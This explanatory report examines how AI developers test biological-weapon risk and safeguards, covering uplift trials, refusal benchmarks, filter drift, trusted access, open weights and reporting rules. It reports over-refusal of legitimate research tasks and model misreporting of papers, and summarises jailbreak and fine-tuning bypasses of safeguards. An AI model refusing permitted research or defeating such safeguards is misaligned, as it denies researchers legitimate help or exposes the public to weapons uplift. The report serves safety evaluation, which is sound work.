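A company could run small trials often, but with ten people in each group it would detect only very large effects, and a series of reassuring results would mostly reflect how small the trials were. Combining the results helps only if the organisers keep the tasks and the marking the same, and even then the model changes from one trial to the next.

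METR mentions that a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting and gives people the latest models, would be better when evidence is needed constantly. Results from the internet-only group don't depend on which model is current, so the organisers could pool them over time and give models to nearly all new recruits. With 500 earlier results for comparison and 153 new people using models, the smallest success rate the trial could reliably detect would fall from about 20% to about 14%. However, the groups would no longer come from the same random draw, so if newer recruits were more skilled, or the internet had become more useful, the organisers could mistake that for uplift.

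Another option is to develop Turner's "correlates of uplift", quick tests that predict what a full trial would show. The benchmarks of 2025 would not have qualified, since they suggested far more help in the laboratory than the trial found. A better measure would have predicted that models help with growing cells but not with joining DNA. One trial isn't enough to establish such a measure, because its intervals are wide and it covers a single generation of models. Researchers would need trials with clearly different amounts of uplift to see whether the measure rises and falls with uplift. METR's proposal of a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks on each model in between, would gradually supply those trials.

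The third option is to apply safeguards without waiting for a trial. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them says the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so Anthropic gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. A company that does this no longer has to prove that its model gives novices no help, so a weak trial does less damage.

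But taking precautions at one threshold does not settle whether a model has reached the next. Anthropic's higher threshold is for a model that could take the place of rare experts in developing novel weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this, "with some uncertainty". It had already found the question much less clear for the previous model, Mythos 5, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Trials with experts would therefore now be the most informative, but METR expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for new research, and the work needs closer supervision.

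For models that a company runs on its own servers, the best course is probably to put safeguards in place first and use a large trial every six months to decide whether to tighten or relax them. METR adds the condition that the company must be able to change the safeguards later. If a trial in March shows that a model released in January is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen the filters. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that once people have downloaded the weights, so it needs the evidence before release. For Beam, the only biological uplift trial Reflection reported was the written exercise with 20 people, though it also had benchmark scores, refusal tests and an outside evaluation. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

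## Testing whether the safeguards hold

If a company can no longer show that its model is too weak to help an attacker, it has to show that its safeguards keep attackers from getting that help. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, yet the company offers it to the general public. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on the safeguards, so the company has to test them as carefully as it tested the model.

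### What there is to test

| Safeguard | How it works | What a tester can measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines a request | How many hazardous requests it refuses and how many harmless ones it answers |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate software blocks a request or an answer | The same two rates, and how long a skilled tester needs to get through |
| Account checks | The company verifies users before giving them wider access | How many false applicants get in |
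| Monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns of use | How much staged misuse they catch, and how quickly |
| Protection of the weights | Security measures stop people from stealing the model's parameters | Whether hired testers can reach them |

Most evaluations cover refusals and filters. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that these evaluations leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Securing the model's weights matters for all the other safeguards, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters, account checks or monitoring.

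Anthropic trains small AI models to recognise hazardous biology from a written set of rules, and uses them as filters. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead. The safety claim for Fable 5 therefore depends partly on how much Opus 5 could help an attacker. As a safety margin, Anthropic also diverts some requests that are very likely harmless. At launch this margin covered almost all of biology. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed it, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

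The 85% cut in diversions helps users but is little evidence of how well the filter works, because a filter that blocked nothing would have cut diversions by 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no rate.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how often a model answers hazardous questions and how often it refuses harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

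| Tier | Prompts | Subject matter | Who should get answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Nobody, except specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to risky topics | Everybody |

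Each model gets two scores. The refuse score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it declines to answer, and the permit score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. Marshall and colleagues put each prompt to each model ten times. Unless a filter blocked the request, three other models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for.

Across 52 models, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refuse score, answered only 76.3%. The harmless prompts it failed to answer were mostly close to risky topics, rather than basic biology questions such as how cells divide.

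If a company reports only an average, such as "95% refused", readers can't tell whether its model has a serious gap on a particular subject. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one subject in the most dangerous tier. Marshall and colleagues leave that subject unnamed for safety. It also made up more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models did not refuse.

BioTIER tests how a model responds to someone who asks once and doesn't try to get around the safeguards. It doesn't check whether the answers are correct or useful to an attacker.

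### Telling drift from noise

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests between early October and early November 2026. On October 29, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a permit score of 37.3%. A week later its permit score was 56.7%, while its refuse score stayed near 99%.

To see whether chance could explain the jump, start with the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a percentage:

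standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n )

Here p is the score and n is the number of prompts. The right n is 144, because only the harmless tier counts towards the permit score. (Using all 542 would make the error look about half as large as it is.) For October 29 this gives

√( 0.373 × 0.627/144 ) ≈ 0.040

or 4 percentage points. A 95% range extends about twice that far either side, from roughly 29% to 45%. For November 5 the range is roughly 49% to 65%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.040² + 0.041²), or about 5.8 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 11 points. The actual gap was 19.4 points, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand times.

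This calculation is cautious because it treats the two tests as if they used different questions. Both used the same 144, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain the change, and the only noise comes from a model answering the same prompt differently on different tries. If SecureBio ran each prompt ten times, as in the original study, and the tries were independent, that noise would rarely exceed 4 points. A reader can therefore ignore changes of a point or two in a permit score and treat changes above 11 points as real. Changes of 5 to 10 points are probably real too, if the marking stayed the same. The wider margin of 8 points on each score still applies to claims about harmless biology questions in general, because these 144 are only a sample of them.

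The refuse score has less random error because it covers 398 prompts. The score for xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% over the same period. A cautious margin of error for that difference is about 5 points, so this drop was also real.

SecureBio traced both changes to the number of requests blocked before the model could answer, which suggests that the companies had adjusted their filters. The same seems to have happened with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refuse score rose from 45.5% in May to 73.5% in July. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. None of the models was renamed. A test result from launch day may therefore describe safeguards that are no longer in place, and a company could weaken its safeguards months later without outsiders noticing unless somebody repeats the test.

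### What refusal rates leave out

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) combines the two error rates into one number, Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that refuses everything scores 0. Among 19 models, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Ranking models by refusal rate alone can therefore favor those that also refuse harmless prompts.

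But J gives the same weight to answering hazardous prompts as to refusing harmless ones. On SecureBio's November figures, Opus 5.5 would score about 0.56 (0.99 − 0.43) and Grok 4.7 about 0.78 (0.80 − 0.02). Grok ranks higher even though it answered about twenty times as many hazardous prompts. A working biologist might well agree with that ranking, but someone mainly worried about a pandemic would not. Companies should publish both error rates and let readers decide how to weigh them.

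Counting refusals also misses answers that fall between refusing and helping. Weidener and colleagues compared 18 frontier models and found that half sometimes hedged on the riskiest prompts and then helped anyway. Mahato (2026) points out in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* that a refusal rate does not measure what information remains in the answers users receive.

Agents are harder to test because the danger may not be obvious from the request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 legitimate tasks based on published research and 46 invented ones that looked like research but concealed a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which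 seemed to react more to a task's wording than to its biology. A filter could therefore score very well on BioTIER and still do badly on tasks like these. The model's own reasoning sometimes caught hazards that the filters missed, but too few requests got past the filters for Wintermute and colleagues to be sure how much this helps.

### How long an expert needs

A determined attacker won't stop at the first refusal, so developers and governments also employ people to try to defeat the safeguards. These testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works for many harmful requests. By December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found one for every system it had tested. Every system would therefore have failed a pass-or-fail test, so the effort testers needed was a more useful measure.

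An expert took 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. But progress was uneven. One model's safeguards took five hours to bypass for biological requests and 10 minutes for another kind of misuse. Two recent models from different companies differed by more than a factor of ten in the time needed for the same kind of request.

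Seven hours isn't much in a project that would take an attacker months. The delay still offers more protection than the figure suggests, because few people have these skills, the institute expects a novice to take far longer, and an attacker would risk detection during those hours. However, the figure comes from one successful attempt, and another expert might have been luckier. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems, so tests that count only human hours may now overstate the protection.

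A company that reports how many hours experts needed to get past its safeguards should also say how many people tried, how skilled they were, what tools they had and how long the unsuccessful ones spent. If one of ten testers succeeded after three hours and the other nine failed after 40 hours each, a report that gave only the three hours or only the nine failures would be accurate but incomplete.

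### Trusted access

Strict filters hinder the people who most need a model that is good at biology. Vaccine researchers, for example, may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Companies have responded with trusted access, which gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI has several such arrangements. It released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, only to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). They had to be doing legitimate research, working to improve human health, and maintaining strong security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for its mainline models, for which the company asks applicants about their organisation and intended uses. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers selected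 institutions a "less restricted version" of its services after reviewing several factors, including their biosafety and security controls. Researchers can apply for advanced capabilities on Anthropic's models through a similar scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

One safeguard result per model is then too few, because very different versions can get the same BioTIER score. Suppose Larkfield offers a trusted version that works exactly as SecureBio recommends, refusing all 249 prompts in the most dangerous tier and answering all 149 in the dual-use tier. Its refuse score is 249/398, or 63%. Now suppose Larkfield's public version refuses every dual-use prompt but answers 149 of the most dangerous ones. It also scores 63%, even though its safeguards have failed badly. Readers therefore need a separate result for each tier and each version,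 along with a description of who can use each version.

The vetting needs testing too. Marshall and colleagues note that users may share their login details or fake their credentials, and that a company can verify someone's identity far more easily than their intentions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the checks to a tool's risk, and says controlled access gives the provider a basis for overseeing what people do with it. This is an advantage over open access, provided somebody uses it. A company that relaxes its filters for a university and doesn't monitor the account has removed a safeguard without replacing it.

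People may also be able to get around the vetting for specialised biological models by having coding agents rebuild them. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of whether agents can do this from limited published information. If agents can do it reliably, restricting access to the original models will achieve much less.

### A common standard, and the trouble with adding up layers

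There is still no agreed way to decide whether a set of safeguards is good enough. When Anthropic released Fable to the public, US officials worried that users could get around its safeguards, and SecureBio describes how they passed on their concerns informally because no established process existed. GovAI makes seven recommendations for a common standard, grouped under four principles:

- **Comparison between companies:** Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the rate of wrongful refusals. Report in a standard form how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
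- **Different versions:** Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering the model.
- **Change over time:** Specify how safeguards will get stronger as uplift increases within a capability tier, and explain how new findings lead to reassessment.
- **Legitimate science:** Give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more capable, and add other oversight wherever this relaxes the model's own restrictions.

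The request for results after a bypass is especially useful because some ways of getting past a filter might also make the model's answers worse. The principle about change over time addresses a weakness in most capability thresholds, which treat a model that has just passed the threshold the same as one far beyond it.

GovAI also sketches how evaluators could combine results for the whole system into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. This is the hardest part of the proposal. Suppose Larkfield's trained refusals miss 10% of hazardous requests and its filter also misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of hazardous requests get past both, but if both miss the same requests, 10% do and the second layer adds nothing. BioTIER gives some reason to expect overlap, because many models shared the same blind spot. Only a test of the complete system can show where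 the true figure lies between 1% and 10%.

The value of monitoring depends on the account checks. Say an attacker keeps rewording a request, and each try has a 1% chance of success. Without monitoring, the attacker will eventually get through. If Larkfield has a 5% chance of closing the account after each failed try, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. An attacker who can open five accounts in turn has about a 60% chance. Testing the filter alone would not reveal this difference. Real attempts are not independent, but the layers affect each other in much the same way.

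It can also be unclear whose safeguard was responsible for a good result. In Mahato's study, two of six configurations passed a test of whether they intervened on the right requests, but both passed because of protections that came with Claude Opus, and the safeguards added afterwards made no improvement. A company building on another developer's model could easily take credit for protection that it did not provide and might lose if the developer changed its filters.

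The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to attack. That position was reasonable in 2025 and mostly still is. If companies do adopt safeguard levels, each level should reflect the attacker's easiest route, since strong safeguards on a model's public version do little to stop someone who can get into a weakly protected version meant for trusted users. A safeguard level would also cover only part of the protection against an attack. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures proposed by RAND, which also include restricting materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers.

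### Openly released weights

Most of these tests assume that the company controls the model. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can switch off the filters and cheaply train the model to stop refusing. The company also can't repair weaknesses discovered later. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes to defeat the safeguards of an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

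The best open-weight model in the original BioTIER study, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts. Even a score of 99% would have described only how the unmodified model behaves. The refusal tests that Reflection AI cited for Beam have the same weakness. A safety claim for an open-weight model has to rest on what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and perhaps trained it further.

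Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is one safeguard that stays with the weights. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for everything in BioTIER's most dangerous tier. The UK AI Security Institute tested the approach on open-weight protein models and found that it was effective and selective but may not survive further training. An evaluator should therefore try to restore the missing ability and report how much data, computation and skill it took.

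Open-weight models also limit how much safeguards on closed models can achieve. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months. It argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if equally capable, permissive open-weight models are available. In the original study, one open-weight model answered 95% of the hazardous prompts. BioTIER did not measure the quality of those answers, and a weaker model's advice may fail where a frontier model's would work.

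The UK AI Security Institute is more positive about the delay, because governments and scientists can use the time to prepare. Four months is enough to warn DNA suppliers about a new kind of order, though probably not to develop and mass-produce a vaccine. How much a closed model's safeguards reduce the risk therefore depends partly on what others do before an open model catches up.

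## Writing and filing the model report

After testing its model and safeguards, a developer has to write up its findings and send the report to whoever is entitled to it. Most outsiders will never see any other evidence about the model's biological risk, so what the developer includes largely determines what anyone else can check.

### Who receives what, and when

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | When |
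| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency report (California) | Every frontier developer; large ones include more | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California) | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
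| Model report (EU code) | Companies that follow the code and have a model with systemic risk | The European AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Public summary (EU code) | The same companies | The public | Only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail, so a one-page summary might be enough. A system card can serve as the report, and the cards from Anthropic and OpenAI go well beyond what the law requires.

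The EU model report must contain much more. The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and model outputs, so that officials can look at the answers behind a score. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, ties the amount of detail to the size of the risk and allows smaller companies to get exemptions from some of the reporting.

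Companies must also update the EU report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. A changed filter probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, so the changes that SecureBio detected after release may never appear in a report.

The public never sees the summaries on internal use. They matter for biology because companies keep helpful-only versions of their models in-house. Developers send the summaries every three months by default, but can set a different reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The duty covers "any assessment" of these risks, so how much a developer has to send depends on how often its own framework requires one.

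Suppose Larkfield is now a large developer. Its engineers start using a new model in February, and it releases the model in May. California may receive a summary of the risks from internal use in the spring, before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. The public gets the transparency report on release day. The AI Office may not get the full report until three weeks later, although it would already have the interim version with the reasons for going ahead. Larkfield can release the model without anyone approving these documents.

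### Redactions and misleading statements

In California, a developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. In the EU, the AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them.

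The Californian rule applies only to material that the developer wrote down and then removed. If Larkfield never mentions how many people took part in its trial, it has redacted nothing and does not have to explain the omission. This is worse for readers than a redaction, which at least shows that something is missing.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it is following its framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but it still gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague conclusions, because "We believe the risk is low" is much harder to prove false than "fewer than 10% of novices succeeded".

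### STREAM, a standard for what to report

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They first consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should give | Why a reader needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
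| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability the test concerns, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question | A score means little until the reader knows what it is evidence of |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, where the marking scheme came from, and who or what did the marking | A short test or careless marking can give a misleading score |
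| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and how the testers tried to get its best performance | A low score may come from refusals or lack of effort |
| Performance | 3 | Averages, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | A single figure may be luck |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there is none | Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether 58% is high |
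| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements | Readers can judge whether the results could have changed the decision |

A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only if people marked the answers and others only if a model did. A test gets one point, half a point or none for each criterion.

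Reports at the time often left out basic facts about method, according to McCaslin and colleagues. Some companies relied on private tests with little documentation, or changed a published test without clearly explaining how. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI used a laboratory protocol test that it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change probably improved the test, but the published results for the original no longer apply to it. McCaslin and colleagues also review work by other researchers, who found that some models were described as "above human average" without a clear account of which humans, and that some tests were run only on versions with safeguards already in place.

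McCaslin and colleagues use invented text to illustrate most of the criteria they explain. In one example, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science students, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would only mean that more testing was needed. A reader who knows this beforehand can tell that a score of 45% is reassuring and that a score of 70% is largely inconclusive.

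The standard counts only what is in the report itself. If a test's designers published expert scores elsewhere, the company gets no credit for them unless it repeats them in its report. This helps readers, who would probably miss some of the evidence if they had to assemble it from several documents.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A company could run a poor test, describe its faults fully and get full marks, so a high grade is not evidence that the model is safe. STREAM is a demanding check on filing, and its main use is to give readers the information they need to judge adequacy for themselves.

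### Reading Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 1, 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a good document to try the standard on because its biological section is long and fairly candid. The quality of the reporting varies considerably between tests. The table compares the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with a newer task, in which the model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the results for others and designs new ones.

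| STREAM group | VCT | RNA design task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | Relevant to known weapons; a score of at least 0.221 counts as "notable"; no sample question | An early sign of skills relevant to novel weapons; two levels count as notable; no sample task |
| Construction and scoring | Multiple choice with images; no number of questions or marking rule | Describes the task and how the scores work; the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics marks people and models alike |
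| Elicitation | No settings, and no clear statement of which version took the test | Final version, with two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens |
| Performance | Mean of 0.58, with error bars on a chart; no number of runs | Eight runs, plus a second condition in which the model could study earlier attempts |
| Baseline | The experts' average, but nothing about who they were | 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology, with two to three hours each |

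Referring readers to earlier system cards for details of the VCT, as Anthropic does, would not satisfy STREAM. Anthropic also gives conflicting accounts of which version of the model it tested. It first says that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several of the published scores come from an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse, because refusals had been lowering some scores. It doesn't list which scores these are. The first statement looks like a drafting error and is hardly materially misleading, but it leaves readers unsure which version scored 0.58.

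Anthropic had also changed how it runs the VCT. Under the old method, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The ranking reversed although neither model had changed, so a gap of three or four points on this test doesn't show which model knows more virology. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic published both sets of scores, which it didn't have to do.

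Anthropic also warns about a test of whether a model can get dangerous orders past DNA suppliers' screening. It says the automatic marking may reject valid answers and pass designs that wouldn't work, and it plans to drop the test.

The section meets STREAM's first criterion on interpretation well, because Anthropic states its conclusion and gives reasons. Anthropic also reports some disagreement among the experts it consulted. In this section, however, it doesn't forecast what the next model might do, say how long staff had to consider the results before release, or explain what result would have changed its conclusion.

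### How Anthropic argued the threshold decision

Anthropic now calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give people with a basic technical background significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate August assessment of all its models, lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous edition, so older conclusions about such weapons may have been based on a different threshold.

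Anthropic spends little time on CB-1 because it already treats the model as having reached that threshold and has the matching safeguards. The remaining decision was about CB-2. In the automated tests, Mythos 5.1 passed nearly all the levels that Anthropic had defined as notable. It failed the DNA screening test, which Anthropic no longer trusts, and did not on average beat the best human on the RNA task. Anthropic calls these scores necessary but not sufficient for a decision, and it based its conclusion mostly on what people found when they worked with the model.

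Outside experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 means help like that of a knowledgeable specialist and 4 means insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. However, the experts thought most of the scenarios they had developed with the model were feasible.

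In another exercise, teams planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, three had general microbiologists, and all had the model and someone skilled at using it. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the general teams, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

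That result seems to count against Anthropic's conclusion, because it suggests that a model can make up for much of a team's missing expertise. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely closed the gap in this scenario. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much of the generalists' success was due to it. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have finished without the model, but the exercise did not test this. The specialists were also not the handful of world-leading experts that CB-2 is about.

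Anthropic concluded that four weaknesses kept the model below CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, went along with poor plans until someone challenged it, sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and made confident estimates that turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to question the model caught such errors, while others built on them. This argument fits a threshold about replacing experts better than any test score would, because a model has not replaced an expert if only an expert can spot its mistakes.

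Anthropic acknowledges a flaw in its evidence that the model is below the threshold. Participants in the exercises generally used the earlier version without refusal training, and Anthropic suspects that the model's weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version. If so, the exercises understated the released model's capabilities, which biases the evidence towards that conclusion. Anthropic says it sees similar weaknesses in the final version and that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. It also cites uplift trials as evidence but gives no results from a trial with a comparison group that lacked the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends larger exercises with people, new tests for CB-2 and independent risk assessments.

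### A series of small steps

Each of these decisions also relied on the one before it. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 a close call, then judged Mythos 5.1 only modestly more capable. Three weeks later, it reasoned that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" that had kept that model below the threshold. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

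Comparing a new model with its predecessor is efficient, and sound for a single step. But if each model is modestly better than the last, the company's models can cross the threshold over a series of releases without any single comparison looking decisive. The word "several" also suggests that Opus 5.5 may have improved on some of the weaknesses, but the summary doesn't list which ones.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the November report on Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, agrees that the model didn't cross CB-2 but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold", and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. In the passages he quotes, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams did with it in an exercise limited to 16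 hours. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If the exercises were comparable, that is a rise of nearly 80% between two models released seven weeks apart. However, no plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

A reader can't tell from this whether a feasibility score of 5, or 30 working days, would have been enough. Probably no single number captures whether a model can replace an expert, but Anthropic could still name in advance a combination of results that would change its mind, such as two experts giving a score of 4 and a plan rated above 5 for feasibility. STREAM calls this a falsification condition, and the EU code asks for something similar.

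### OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a more helpful layout, with separate sections for tests of its High biological threshold, tests of its Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments". This partly meets the STREAM criterion on how much weight each test carries. Readers of Anthropic's card have to work out that weight from the argument.

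OpenAI rated both models in the release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). So both companies treat their best models as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Because the companies used largely different tests and define the higher threshold differently, the ratings don't show which model is closer to it.

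Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test, so the answers can't have been in the model's training data. Another test, EUREKA-Bench, grades a model's new methods for computational biology separately on accuracy and novelty. It therefore tests for new ideas, the lack of which Anthropic counted as disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. OpenAI explains clearly what these tests measure and why that matters, but 21 results is a small set, and the label "exploratory" leaves unclear what OpenAI would do if a model scored high.

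Under STREAM, a report should also state how long the developer had to consider the results before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for one part of the evidence. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and its final report on Friday, November 13, and OpenAI released the model on Tuesday, November 17. Those four days were enough time to read the final report, but not to repeat a test if a result looked wrong.

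### GovAI's recommendations for the EU

The European rules require the fullest report, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that they leave companies a lot of discretion. It identifies three problems. The AI Office can't easily compare companies, because their methods, baselines and formats differ. Companies have mostly evaluated the ordinary public version of a model, and have evaluated other settings, such as trusted access, less consistently. Officials can also see little of how a company notices and acts on a worrying biological finding, before or after release.

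GovAI prioritises five of the nine recommendations, the first of which is to evaluate the risks of trusted access. This would cover models such as Mythos 5.2, which biomedical organisations can apply to use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A report that followed the recommendation would describe who gets access, which restrictions the company lifts for them, and what a dishonest user could do without those restrictions. OpenAI already reports separately on its life sciences model in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which has sections on biological tests, trust-based access and safeguards.

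The second priority is a process for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting. A model report would name who reviews a new finding, what makes them escalate it and how quickly they must act. It could also list problems that the company fixed before release. For example, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public filters would have caught these requests anyway. But a reader who saw only the final result would not learn that the model's inner safeguards had been weak.

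The third priority is to report how well safeguards perform and withstand attack. The EU report would then include the kind of results that GovAI had already called for in its June proposal for a common standard.

The fourth is to map each capability threshold to a named response. A reader of Anthropic's card can't easily tell what crossing CB-2 would change, because Anthropic has already given Mythos 5.1 expanded safeguards without deciding that the model had crossed that threshold. This caution is commendable, but it makes the threshold decision less informative. A mapping would show what further steps CB-2 would require, and therefore how much depends on the four weaknesses.

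The fifth priority, a standard format for reporting uplift, would do most to help officials compare companies. At present, one company may report a ratio of scores on written plans and another a difference in success rates in a laboratory. The format could at least require companies to report the success rate in each group, the number and background of the participants, the task, and what the comparison group was allowed to use.

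GovAI acknowledges that some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code. But companies could adopt most of these five in their next reports without waiting for either.

### How much to publish

The case for secrecy is that test details may help an attacker, and that published questions can leak into training data and spoil the test. Companies also want to protect their methods from competitors, which is a legitimate interest but not a safety reason.

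But outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they know nothing about. Other researchers can't improve it, and a government that relies on the result may be too cautious or not cautious enough. For an open-weight model, outsiders have only until the release to object.

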